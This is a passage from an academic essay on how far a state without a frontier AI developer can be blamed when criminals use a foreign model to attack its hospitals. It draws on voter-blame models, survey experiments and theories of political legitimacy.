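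Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016), in *The Transfer of Duties*, explain the idea with a poor community of a hundred people. An earthquake destroys everything that ten of them own, and none of the other 90 can do much to help alone. Each of the 90 should therefore try to get a group to help. They can begin by telling the others that they will do their part if they reasonably believe the others will, and then act if that condition is met. They might also join an existing group or persuade it to help. People who take these steps in good faith have done their duty even if the group fails, though learning of the failure may give them a new duty.

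The example is about individuals, but governments can make conditional promises too. M could announce that it will stop buying from the company if 20 other countries do the same. The announcement requires very little of M unless the others agree, so it is hard to excuse M for saying nothing. Keeping the promise would be harder if M's hospitals depended on the model, and Collins and Lawford-Smith do not require anyone to act when the burden would be disproportionate.

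The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows how far governments are from forming such a group. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

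The shared alerts could help a country like M, and almost any government could make similar promises. But to act, a group needs a way to make decisions and assign tasks, and the Paris Call's promises do not commit anyone to refuse a dangerous model.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Every UN member can support the proposal without giving up much. Leicht would expect little from it, because he thinks the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects.

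Even willing governments would have to agree on which models to regulate. Korea's threshold for training computation is ten times the EU's, and Korea also requires that a model be state of the art and pass a test of severity. A model trained with computation between the two thresholds would fall under the EU's strictest rules but outside Korea's.

A more ambitious plan would turn non-host states into hosts. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht argues that such countries should build their own frontier models together. Reed (2026), who interviewed him in June, reports that he doubts they will. One obvious reason is the expense. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025. It suggests a smaller joint effort, focused on industrial uses of AI, that would preserve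 some choice and bargaining power. Only a group of fairly rich countries could attempt even that, so M can't be at fault for having no frontier developer of its own.

### Limiting the damage at home

M can make its hospitals harder to attack and quicker to recover without anyone's permission. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve Britain's defences, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It is too early to know how well either will work.

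A smaller country could not afford all of this, but it could take the basic measures that would have protected British hospitals from WannaCry. Its hospitals could also keep protected backups, arrange a second AI supplier and practise working on paper. These precautions would shorten a shutdown even if an attacker's AI model found an unknown flaw.

The poorest states might struggle to pay even for these measures, but other governments that want fewer safe targets for criminals would have a reason to help.

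### Which of M's failures still have an excuse

Suppose M is a functioning state of five million people that has known since WannaCry in 2017 that criminals attack hospitals. It still has an excuse for the model's release and for the freedom of the group in T, because nothing it could reasonably have done since then would have given it control over either. It also has an excuse for lacking a testing institute as large as Britain's. If it proposed a joint refusal and the other countries declined, it has an excuse for the absence of a joint refusal too.

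M has no such excuse for leaving hospitals without protected backups, or for never giving its health ministry the power to require them. It had nine years to change the law, so it is to blame for the closures that better security would have prevented, even if the ministry had no legal power when they happened.

M's responsibility is less clear if it never proposed a joint refusal. Suppose a proposal would have had a 20% chance of bringing the other countries together, and the safer model they obtained a 50% chance of stopping this attack. The proposal would then have had only a 10% chance of preventing the shutdown. M is to blame for not making it, since it would have taken so little effort, but it would be unfair to blame M for the shutdown on that ground.

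A cheap ten-year contract with the company is easier to excuse if M signed it before June 2026, when the American government's order showed how suddenly a model can become unavailable. If M signed it later, M would need a good reason for relying on one supplier.

If M were much poorer, it might have had to choose between backups and a small team of testers. If it chose the backups, which would probably be the right choice, its citizens could not fairly blame it for having no testers.

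## Whether citizens excuse governments for what they cannot control

M's citizens may blame it anyway. Few of them will read an inquiry's findings, and some who do won't believe them. They could also make the opposite mistake and forgive ministers who left the hospitals without backups. Political scientists have studied how voters treat outside causes mostly through the economy, which matters to nearly everyone and which governments only partly control.

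### What a fair-minded voter could work out

Suppose a voter wants to know only how competent the government is. The voter sees an outcome, *y*, such as economic growth or how well the hospitals ran this year. The outcome is the sum of the government's competence, *c*, and an outside shock, *s*:

*y* = *c* + *s*

Zero stands for the average in each case, so a negative *s* means bad luck. Luck and competence are independent. The voter can't see either of them separately, and the best estimate of *c* is:

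*y* × var(*c*) / (var(*c*) + var(*s*))

Here "var" is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. The fraction is the share of the outcome that the voter should put down to the government. (The formula is exact if *c* and *s* follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Otherwise it is the best estimate the voter can get by multiplying *y* by a fixed number.)

If competence and luck both have a variance of 1, the fraction is 0.5. If luck has a variance of 9 instead, the fraction is only 0.1, and a voter who sees an outcome of −4 should lower their estimate of the government's competence by just 0.4. The same fraction applies to good outcomes, so a government that wants to be excused for a bad year can't claim much credit for a good one.

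The voter can learn much more by looking at a second country that suffered the same shock. With a variance of 9, the best estimate is about 0.53 times the outcome at home minus 0.47 times the neighbour's. If both countries score −4, the shock probably explains most of the bad outcome, and the voter should lower their estimate by only 0.2. If the home country scores −4 but the neighbour had an average year, the voter should lower it by 2.1. If the home country scores −4 and the neighbour −6, the voter should raise it by 0.7.

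| What the voter sees | Variance of the shock | Weight on own outcome | Weight on neighbours' average | Uncertainty about competence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country only | 1 | 0.50 | – | 50% |
| Own country only | 9 | 0.10 | – | 90% |
| Own country and one neighbour | 9 | 0.53 | −0.47 | 47% |
| Own country and ten neighbours | 9 | 0.91 | −0.90 | 9% |

One neighbour therefore restores much of what the shock hid, and ten restore nearly all of it.

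Kosmidis's *International Constraints and Electoral Decisions* describes two accounts of how voters judge governments for the economy. Duch and Stevenson think voters distinguish domestic from international causes and give the economy less weight when international causes dominate. Kayser and Peress think voters compare their own country's economy with those of other countries.

Citizens of M can judge their government by comparing it with others only if other countries suffered the same shock. WannaCry hit at least 100 countries, so British voters could have asked which country's hospitals coped best. If the group in T attacks M alone, M's citizens have no such comparison. Voters can also mistake luck for competence. In May 2026, a European could have noticed that Britain had tested Mythos while the European Commission was still asking to see it, but that difference was partly Anthropic's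 choice.

The model also assumes that competence helps by the same amount every year, which is wrong for hospital security. Backups have no visible effect until an attack, when they may limit the number of hospitals that close to 20 instead of 60. Voters can therefore learn more about M's preparations from the week of an attack than from nine years without one.

### Elections in open economies

"Economic voting" means supporting the government when the economy does well and opposing it when it does badly. Using elections from 75 countries over 27 years, Hellwig and Samuels (2007), in *Voting in open economies*, found that exposure to the world economy weakens the connection between economic performance and support for the party in power. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since outside shocks should matter more in an open economy.

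Many people seem to know that the world economy affects their country's economy. *Compensation or Constraint?* (Marshall and Fisher 2013) cites a survey by Hellwig in ten mostly rich countries. In nine, more people attributed their country's economic circumstances to the world economy than to the government. The exception was the United States, which was also the country least exposed to the world economy.

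Latin American voters have behaved very differently. Presidents' popularity and their chances of staying in power have largely followed American interest rates and the prices of exports such as oil, copper and soybeans. The region's economies depend heavily on these, but presidents don't control them, so a fair-minded voter would react to growth only a little.

Carlos Andrés Pérez governed Venezuela during the oil boom of the 1970s and left office popular. He later won a second term by promising to bring back prosperity, but oil was now cheap. After mass protests and two coup attempts, he lost the presidency before his term ended. Pérez's own policies, which included unpopular austerity measures, might explain some of this, but they can't explain what happened across the region in the 2000s. When Chinese demand pushed up export prices, popularity soared for both the right-wing Álvaro Uribe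 in Colombia and the left-wing Hugo Chávez in Venezuela. When prices fell, presidents across the region lost support.

The size of the booms and busts doesn't justify such strong reactions. In the model, raising the variance of the shock from 1 to 9 makes outcomes more than twice as variable, but the fair-minded voter discounts those outcomes so heavily that a typical year changes their opinion less than half as much as before.

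Latin Americans could have seen from neighbouring countries that economies across the region were rising and falling together. But better information may not help much. In survey experiments there, learning about the outside causes changed the judgements of only the more politically sophisticated people, and only slightly. Weak welfare systems probably matter too, because a family that loses its income in a recession will find it hard to treat the recession as evidence about *c*.

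### Telling people that the government's hands are tied

Kosmidis tested the excuse in Greece in June 2014, when the country depended on international loans with strict conditions but the loan programme was due to end soon. Interviewers telephoned about 1,100 people and assigned them at random to three groups. They told one group that the government would have full freedom to make economic policy, told another that it would have none, and told a control group neither. They then asked everyone how they expected the economy to do over the next two or three years and how they would vote.

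Economic expectations mattered about equally to the votes of all three groups. If people excuse a constrained government, expectations should have mattered less to those who heard that it had no room to act. Across the whole sample, moving from extreme pessimism to extreme optimism about the economy raised the chance of voting for the governing coalition by about 47 percentage points. Those who heard that the government would be free to act held it more responsible for the economy, so they had taken in the message, but they gave the economy about the same weight when voting.

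If the experiment's groups were of equal size, each had fewer than 400 people, so Kosmidis could have missed a modest difference. The "no room" message described the situation Greeks were already in, and it did not change whom they held responsible. The experiment therefore mainly shows that giving a government more freedom doesn't increase economic voting. Kosmidis also asked about the economy's future, whereas M's citizens would be judging something that had already happened.

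Le Gall and Devine (2021), in *Do perceived economic constraints affect performance voting?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used a survey of about 2,000 Belgians after the May 2019 election to test the theory that voters will judge a government on other matters if they think it cannot control the economy. Respondents said whether the EU and globalisation left their government enough leeway over the economy, and whether problems such as unemployment, burglaries and carbon emissions had grown.

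The study found little support for the theory that voters excuse governments they believe are constrained from outside. For each step on a five-point scale towards thinking that unemployment had risen, respondents were about five percentage points less likely to have voted for the governing parties. Belief in outside constraints did not consistently weaken such effects, or strengthen the effects of non-economic issues. Some results fitted the theory, including one on asylum in Flanders, but about as many pointed the other way. A check on a 2009 survey of 19,788 people in 26 countries produced the same result, though that survey measured constraints less directly.

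Another Greek experiment suggests that voters may forgive a government that visibly tried. After taking office in January 2015, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras sought better terms from Greece's lenders, failed, and in July accepted a harsh new agreement. Shortly before the September election, interviewers telephoned 1,018 people. They told one group that Tsipras had not improved Greece's position, a second that he seemed to have done everything he could, and a third that he had done everything he could without success, while a control group heard none of these statements.

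Hearing only about the failure, or only about the effort, had no clear effect. Hearing about both persuaded an estimated 7% of people to support the party of Tsipras, who won the election. The effect was about 15 percentage points among those who agreed that Greeks had suffered more than other peoples, and there was no effect among the rest.

This is encouraging for a government in M that proposed a joint refusal to buy from the company and failed to get one. But it also gives ministers a reason to make a show of trying. They might gain more votes from a public quarrel with the company in H than from quietly paying for backups, though the backups would do more for patients.

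### Why the results conflict

The studies partly answer different questions. Hellwig and Samuels compared countries, whereas Kosmidis, like Le Gall and Devine, compared people within a country or group of countries. Openness could weaken economic voting even if no voter thought about how much control the government had. If Kayser and Peress are right, voters in open economies see their country's growth rise and fall with that of other countries, so they find less difference to reward or punish. Kosmidis thinks such comparisons also explain the Greek case, where the economy shrank so much more than the European average that voters who compared the two had reason to blame the government.

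How much voters judge governments on the economy also depends on how well the economy is doing. In good times voters can think about crime or corruption, but in a deep recession the economy takes priority over other issues. Kosmidis points out that economic integration grew fastest in the last two decades of the 20th century, when times were fairly good. Prosperity may therefore have caused some of the decline in economic voting that researchers attribute to globalisation.

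Party loyalty makes surveys hard to interpret. A government's supporters have a motive to blame a recession on foreigners, and its opponents to blame the government. Research in Spain found this pattern, although the two biases seemed to cancel out across the whole sample. An earlier study of the 1997 French and 2001 British elections found that people who thought their government was constrained gave the economy less weight when voting. But some of them may have decided whom to support before deciding whom to hold responsible. Kosmidis avoided this problem by assigning the messages at random.

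Voters may also believe that the constraint is the government's own fault. Le Gall and Devine cite work by Kosmidis suggesting that Greeks blamed their government for putting the country in a position where lenders could dictate its policies. These voters had considered the excuse and rejected it, for much the same reason as the professor who blames the student for going to the cinema. An inquiry in M might well find the government at fault for the hospitals' backups, but not for the model's release.

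The experiments are better evidence of whether an excuse persuades people than the comparisons between countries, because the experiments tested the excuse itself. They give M's ministers little reason to expect forgiveness just for blaming causes abroad. But both experiments took place in Greece during a debt crisis, so they don't show how voters would react to a cyberattack in an otherwise normal year.

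### Choosing a convenient comparison

The model's fair-minded voter compares M with whichever country suffered the same shock, but real voters can choose a country that makes their government look good or bad. The political scientists Michael Becher, Sylvain Brouard and Daniel Stegmueller tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic with survey experiments in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. They let some people choose which comparison to see and assigned comparisons to others. People who could choose tended to look for information that agreed with their existing views of their government.

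With the earlier numbers, if M scored −4, a supporter could pick the neighbour with −6 and conclude that the government was better than average. An opponent could pick the neighbour with an average year and conclude that it was much worse. Both would be using the right formula. An auditor who published results for every country hit by the same attack would make such selective comparisons harder, though people could still ignore the auditor.

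### Voters who stay at home

Some citizens may see little point in voting if the government can't do much. Marshall and Fisher use a classic model of turnout in which a person votes if *P* × *B* − *C* + *D* is greater than zero. *P* is the chance that the person's vote changes the result, *B* is the benefit of changing it, *C* is the cost of voting, and *D* is the person's sense of duty. If outside forces leave every party with much the same policies, *B* shrinks and some people stay at home.

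Marshall and Fisher looked for this effect in 23 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2007. Turnout fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points over the period. They removed each country's long-term trend, because any two things that change steadily over time will appear related. They found that turnout fell as foreigners came to own more of an economy, while trade had no systematic effect. By their estimate, foreign ownership could explain up to two-thirds of the large declines in turnout.

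One suggested reason foreign ownership may reduce turnout is that investors can move their money abroad more easily than trade can shift, so governments have to be more careful not to upset them. But national figures can't show why anyone stayed at home. Jack Vowles studied more than 40 democracies and found that people in open economies did not see their governments as more constrained. Foreign ownership may therefore reduce turnout in some other way, for example by making the parties more alike.

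### The use of unfair voters

Scharpf (2007) argues in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* that politicians gain little by shifting blame. Germany's federal government shares many decisions with regional leaders, and political scientists worry that voters can't tell who is responsible. Scharpf is less worried about responsiveness, because dissatisfied voters "are not obliged to be fair when they punish a government".

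He saw the same thing happen with EU rules, which national governments have to carry out. He writes that the EU handled the scare over BSE, or mad cow disease, badly, but national governments had to slaughter the healthy cattle and call out the police against protesters. Two German ministers resigned, but voters could not vote out the EU as they could a national government.

Voters who attribute every outcome to the government are unfair, but they give it a strong reason to try. Suppose M's health minister could improve the outcome by one unit through better security, and the shock has a variance of 9. A fair-minded voter who looks only at M would raise their estimate of the government by 0.1, giving the minister hardly any credit, while a voter who attributes everything to the government would raise it by a full unit.

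However, that voter would also vote out good governments that had bad luck and keep poor ones that had good luck. A voter who compares M with one neighbour does reasonably well on both counts, giving the minister 0.53 units of credit and making fewer mistakes about who is competent. M's citizens would therefore do better to ask how other countries' hospitals coped than to accept or reject every excuse.

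### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Large international surveys on AI have asked whom people trust to regulate it. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put this question to people in 25 countries in 2025. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April. According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, a median of 55% had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 32% did not. (The median is the middle figure when the countries are ranked.)

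Citizens did not trust their own country more when it had more control over AI companies. Trust was highest in India, at 89%, though India has no frontier developer. About two-thirds or more trusted their own country in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, which also have none. In the United States, the main host of frontier developers, 44% trusted their country and 47% did not. Trust was lowest in Greece, at 22%.

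In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, people also trusted the EU more than either host state, with medians of 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Respondents might have been thinking of the EU's stricter laws, but general feelings about a country also affect the answers. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were also more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI, which resembles the party loyalty found in studies of the economy.

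Pew's newer survey covers 37 countries (Lippert et al., 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). In seven middle-income countries where Pew asked about regulation, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU.

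The 2025 medians came from a different and generally richer set of countries, so they don't show that trust in the EU collapsed within a year. Moira Fagan, who co-authored the survey, said that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries, which probably raised China's figure for AI too.

Small differences in a question may also change the answer. *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* (dev.ua) cites a Stanford University report in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Pew's 44% figure was for Americans' trust in their country, not their government. People may well trust their country's institutions more than whoever is in office, though the surveys could also differ for other reasons.

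These figures measure trust in what a government will do, so they do not show whether people would blame or excuse it after an attack. Someone in M who answers "no trust" may think the government is lazy or may think it is powerless, and only the second is a reason to excuse it. Someone who answers "a lot of trust" may be the angriest if an attack closes hospitals. The surveys also came too early to measure much of the reaction to the American order of 12 June 2026, which showed people abroad how little say their governments had.

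Researchers could test this more directly with an experiment. They could describe the hospital attack to all participants, tell one group that the AI model came from abroad, a second that the health ministry had ignored a warning, and a third both, then ask how each group would vote. If the model's foreign origin reduced blame even among people who knew about the ignored warning, ministers could escape punishment for their own failure.

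## When a gap between responsibility and control undermines legitimacy

Such an experiment would show whether M's citizens still support their ministers, but not whether M still has the right to rule, because voters can throw out a government without doubting the state behind it. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, distinguishes the state, which is a lasting structure of institutions, from the government, which is whoever holds its main offices at the moment. M's ministers might lose their jobs after a week of closed hospitals, but whether the closures also damage M's legitimacy depends on why people should accept a state's rule.

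### Why losing control might cost a state its legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues in *Governing in Europe* (1999) that economic and legal integration has weakened the problem-solving capacity, "and hence the democratic legitimacy", of national governments.

Scharpf had explained this "hence" a year earlier in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), where he asks why people should obey a law they dislike. He finds two answers in Abraham Lincoln's description of democracy as government by the people and for the people.

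Government by the people gives a law input legitimacy, meaning that people have a reason to obey it because it came from their own elections and debates. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people, where the reason to obey is that the government solves problems people could not solve alone, through the market, or by volunteering. It also requires limits, such as courts and protected rights, so that officials and majorities don't use their power only for themselves.

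M's courts and elections work as well after the attack as before it. But if M can't keep its hospitals open, its citizens lose part of their second reason to obey.

Democratic theorists could long ignore this problem because they assumed that a state could do almost anything within its own borders. On that assumption, voters could fairly hold a government accountable for any failure. Scharpf thinks the assumption was nearly true in the decades after the Second World War, when Western governments could keep out foreign goods and stop money from leaving. They have since lost much of that control. A government that raises taxes on companies now risks driving them abroad, so it tends to shift the tax burden toward people and property that cannot move.

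Input legitimacy suffers too. Germany's central bank could put people out of work in France by setting interest rates that nobody there had authorised.

M's position differs a little from the one Scharpf describes, because M never controlled frontier AI. M has instead lost the ability to keep its hospitals safe mainly by its own efforts.

*Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) argues that a policy needs stronger justification the more it interferes with people's lives, liberty or property. By similar reasoning, closed emergency rooms should damage M's legitimacy more than a failure to regulate AI-written advertising. Scharpf also doubts that a democracy can use one kind of legitimacy to make up fully for a deficit in the other, so free elections would not fully compensate M's citizens for hospitals that keep closing.

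### What cooperation costs

M could recover some capacity by acting with other states, but Scharpf thinks this would reduce its input legitimacy. In his example, three countries want to solve a problem together but prefer different solutions. Suppose they are negotiating how strictly to test AI models, on a scale where 0 means no joint rule. Voters in country A want a 1, those in B a 3 and those in C a 5. Each country's loss is the distance between what its voters want and what they get.

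| Outcome | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint rule (0) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| A's preferred rule (1) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B's preferred rule (3) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C's preferred rule (5) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

If negotiators could accept only what their own voters wanted, there would be no rule. All three countries could agree on a rule of 1, since each prefers it to nothing. A rule of 3 has the smallest total loss, but A would veto it because it would rather have no rule. B and C can get A to agree by each giving it a favour worth one unit. A's loss is then 0, B's is 1 and C's is 3, so B and C do better than they would with a rule of 1, and A does no worse.

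This is good for output legitimacy, but A's minister must explain to voters who wanted a 1 why they have a 3 and two favours. A full explanation might reveal what the other governments said in confidence, and A's parliament can't change the deal without risking its collapse. Opponents can easily claim that a tougher negotiator would have got more. When West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, defended a disappointing agreement with the occupying powers, the opposition leader called him "the Chancellor of the Allies".

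Majority voting among countries would remove the veto, but people generally accept being outvoted only by a majority they feel part of. Scharpf borrows an example from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, in which Germany annexes Denmark and full representation in the German parliament hardly consoles the Danes.

### The quality of the process

Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third standard, "throughput" legitimacy, for what happens between input and output. It depends on whether officials work efficiently, answer for their decisions, let the public see how they reached them, and listen to organised groups outside government. Schmidt calls this governing with the people. She developed the standard for the EU, but it applies equally to a national health ministry.

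M has much more control over its process than over its output. It can't decide how the company in H trains a model, but it can decide whether to publish its hospital security audits, consult nurses about the emergency plan and answer parliament's questions promptly. If it does none of these things, it can't blame anyone abroad for that failure.

Schmidt argues that the three kinds of legitimacy affect and can reinforce one another. For example, an open inquiry into the shutdown might lead to better backups. But a transparent ministry whose hospitals keep closing would still fall short on output legitimacy.

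### Habermas's diagnosis and two remedies

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas describes much the same problem. CounterPunch's *Habermas on the Three Tiered Model of Global Governance Without World Government* (2022) quotes his view that economic interdependence and cross-border risks are overtaxing states' "territorial range of operation and their chains of legitimation". Such a chain runs from voters through parliament to the officials who decide. It connects M's voters to their health minister, but not to the person who approved the model's release. Habermas says that global networks have broken the match between the people who make political decisions and the people those decisions affect.

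Habermas and Scharpf differ more over the remedy. Habermas thinks that in a democracy the people who must obey a law should be able to see themselves as its authors. If states can no longer handle problems alone, he wants democratic institutions to extend beyond them, starting with a more federal EU. Scharpf doubts that Europeans feel enough like one people to accept majority decisions on matters they care about deeply. He looks for a remedy in each country's political debate.

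Governments claim credit for good outcomes and oppositions blame them for bad ones, so both encourage voters to believe that the state controls everything. Scharpf contrasts this with Switzerland, Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands, small countries with long-open economies whose citizens learned not to expect the state to control so much. These countries prospered, and at least some small open countries seemed to have higher public trust than larger ones. He concludes that in such countries "democratic legitimacy no longer presupposes omnipotence".

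This evidence is only suggestive, because all four countries are also rich and well run. The experiments on voters give Scharpf's argument little support, but hearing one sentence from an interviewer is very different from living through decades of realistic debate, so he could still be right. If he is, losing control damages legitimacy mainly where people have been led to expect control.

### Can a limited state keep its full right to rule?

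Others would say that M's inability does not affect its right to rule. For Buchanan, a state is legitimate if it is morally justified in wielding political power, that is, in trying to be the only body that makes, applies and enforces law in its territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a standard of minimal justice, so a state can meet it and still have serious faults. Buchanan adds the strict condition that only a democratic government can be legitimate where democratic authorisation is possible. M meets this condition even while its hospitals are shut.

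Buchanan and Keohane offer a more detailed standard with three parts:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of switching.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct roughly matches its own stated procedures and goals.

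An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. Their example of poor integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and critics charged that the UN had not followed its own accountability procedures.

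M seems to pass. It did not attack anyone, no other government of M could have controlled the company, and M has not pretended to control it.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. In *Governance and Legitimacy*, Keohane (2007) also applied it to weak states. He added a fourth condition, that an institution must not rest on plainly false beliefs and must report fairly accurately on what it does. He said that weakness does not make global institutions illegitimate, and that treating them as illegitimate because they are weak would only weaken them further.

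Keohane relied heavily on comparative benefit when judging states. He thought Pakistan's government under Pervez Musharraf might meet this standard because its likely successors were worse. Zimbabwe's government under Robert Mugabe did not, because Mugabe's earlier record showed that the country could have a much better one.

Scharpf, commenting on Keohane's speech, had doubts about holding global bodies and national governments to the same standard. Global bodies seldom deal with the public directly, because they rely on national governments to carry out and enforce their decisions. People may therefore hold national governments to stricter requirements.

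Scharpf seems right, and the standard needs two changes before it fits M. Buchanan and Keohane do not require global institutions to be democratic, because there is no global public that could govern them. M has a public, so it should have to meet Buchanan's democratic condition. They also expect many global institutions only to respect human rights, not to play a major part in promoting them. That is too little to ask of a state, which is primarily responsible for its own people. If M persistently failed to provide protection it could provide, this should count against its legitimacy.

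The comparative benefit standard is the easiest to carry over, because it already depends on what is feasible. M can't fail it for lacking a power that no feasible government of M could have. M might begin to fail it if its government could, with little sacrifice, join a bloc that foreign companies obey, and stayed out only from pride.

None of these writers distinguishes the ways a state's control can fall short of its responsibilities. Extending their arguments to AI gives different answers for four kinds of state.

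### A state that cannot act and says so

No government outside the United States could restore access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after the American directive of June 2026. Suppose M's health minister says so the next morning and tells hospitals how to switch to another model. M loses a little output legitimacy by Scharpf's argument, because its citizens have lost a service that it can't restore, but it keeps its full right to rule by Buchanan and Keohane's standard. M's process may even look better than before, since the minister was prompt and open.

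M's sociological legitimacy is harder to predict. People who have long known that M depends on foreign technology will probably take the news calmly, but people who thought M was in charge may not.

Honesty would not help M indefinitely. If its ministers had to make the same announcement every month about hospitals, banks and power stations, citizens could fairly ask what they were getting for their taxes and obedience. M might still be the best state available to them, but its output legitimacy would be very low, and a union with its neighbours would start to look better.

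### A state that claims control it lacks

The EU's AI Act is only a partial example of this gap, because it gives the European Commission real powers over foreign developers. But a minister in an EU country would be wrong to tell voters that the Act now prevents criminals from using a dangerous model against their hospitals. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and lawyers question whether the Act covers testing before release. Rost (2026) adds in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the technical standards supporting the Act are late, and that legislators have extended some deadlines to late 2027.

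The minister's claim damages the normative legitimacy of the minister's own state, because the state's performance does not match what it says it does. The claim also violates Keohane's condition about accurate reporting. It weakens input legitimacy too, since voters who think the problem is solved won't ask candidates what they would do about it.

Sociological legitimacy, however, may rise for a while, because people like to hear that they are safe and there may be no evidence against the minister's claim until the first attack. After that, the state may lose more trust than if it had never made the claim. The hospitals may also be less prepared, because managers who believe the minister have less reason to pay for backups.

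Buchanan and Keohane are concerned with a "pattern of egregious disparity" between what an institution does and what it professes, so one overconfident speech would not make a state illegitimate. A ministry that repeated the speech's claim for years after its own experts had corrected it would come much closer to that pattern.

### A state that could act but pleads inability

If a company refused to show a model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a minister could correctly say that nothing can be done under today's law, but Parliament could change the law. Rost notes that a proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluation mandatory, and that no such law had passed by early 2026.

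A real minister in this position might have good reasons for caution, such as the risk that companies would keep their best models out of Britain. If that trade-off were explained, voters could accept or reject the minister's judgement, but saying "we can't" presents a choice as a necessity.

This harms input legitimacy most, because voters can't influence a decision they don't know anyone is making. Scharpf warns that governments are increasingly tempted to protect their decisions from criticism at home by using Bismarck's principle that foreign policy comes before domestic politics. Output legitimacy also suffers if the law would have worked, and normative legitimacy suffers because there was a feasible alternative. Buchanan and Keohane argue that when an institution stays much less effective than it could be, people have reason to think its leaders are grossly incompetent or not serious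 about their goals.

Most of this damage should fall on the government rather than the state, because voters who recognize the excuse as false can replace the ministers who used it. If every party gives the same false excuse for 20 years, the fault looks more like the state's. If voters believe the excuse, the state keeps its sociological legitimacy without deserving it.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a government's claim that it couldn't act is true. Buchanan and Keohane suggest a practical test for a similar problem with global institutions. Whether an institution withholds the information people need to judge its effectiveness is much easier to see than whether it is effective. If it persistently withholds that information, they presume that it is illegitimate. That presumption may be too harsh for a whole state with a free press and elections. But a government that claims it couldn't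 act deserves less benefit of the doubt if it won't publish a list of the measures it considered.

### A host state whose decisions bind foreigners

The June directive also cut off people in countries like M, who could not vote in the United States. By Habermas's argument, the directive lacked input legitimacy for them, much as German interest rates did for the French.

It is less clear that the United States lost any legitimacy. It gave an order to an American company and did not claim to rule M's citizens, and Buchanan defines political power as exercised within a jurisdiction. American voters may have approved of the order, so M's citizens might do better to call it unfair than illegitimate.

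The all-affected principle would support a stronger complaint, but it also has difficulties. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh makes a narrower argument about borders, that a state must justify its coercion democratically to everyone it coerces, including the foreigners it keeps out. His argument does not clearly apply here because, although the directive singled out foreigners, the government coerced Anthropic and not its customers.

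Buchanan and Keohane think the consent of democratic states is not enough to make a global institution legitimate, partly because democracies neglect foreigners. By the same reasoning, a free election in H does not give people in M a reason to accept H's decisions about AI.

When H switches off a model, M may lose more legitimacy than H, even though H made the decision, because M's hospitals lose the service and M's citizens complain to M. H could reduce the damage without giving foreigners a vote. Following Schmidt's standard, it could give notice, publish its reasons and consult the governments whose hospitals use the model. The June directive gave little notice, and officials published little of their evidence.

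### Rules that people can recognise as their own

Even if H were considerate, M's citizens would still live under rules that somebody else wrote. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that good performance does not solve this problem. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in its sociological sense, and thinks people accept power as rightful when institutions that represent them write the rules. For example, social media companies made it far easier to publish and organise, but the public still questioned why a few firms should govern speech.

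The companies' own procedures helped only in part. Meta set up an Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts and gives reasons, much like a court. Abiri thinks such a board can make Meta's decisions less arbitrary but can't explain why Meta should have so much power.

Abiri proposes three principles. "Integration" means that institutions people already recognise, such as parliaments and regulators, should make the rules for important AI systems. "Familiarity" means that these institutions should explain the rules in forms that local people know and can use. "Contestation" means that people should be able to challenge a decision and have someone impartial review it. Countries have different institutions and ways of giving reasons, so Abiri doubts that any single global design would be accepted everywhere.

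M could apply all three principles to the AI systems in its hospitals. Its parliament could set the rules, its health ministry could publish the reasons in plain language, and patients could appeal. But M could not enforce an order for the company in H to retrain its model.

Abiri suggests that national or city-level bodies could write basic rules for a model used worldwide, and that each country could add its own layer. But the most important safeguards for M would be in the basic rules, because M's own layer would not apply to the group in T. M's citizens might reasonably prefer an effective safeguard that somebody else wrote to an ineffective one of their own. Abiri's argument is therefore stronger for rules about how M uses AI than for rules about what a model will do for criminals abroad.

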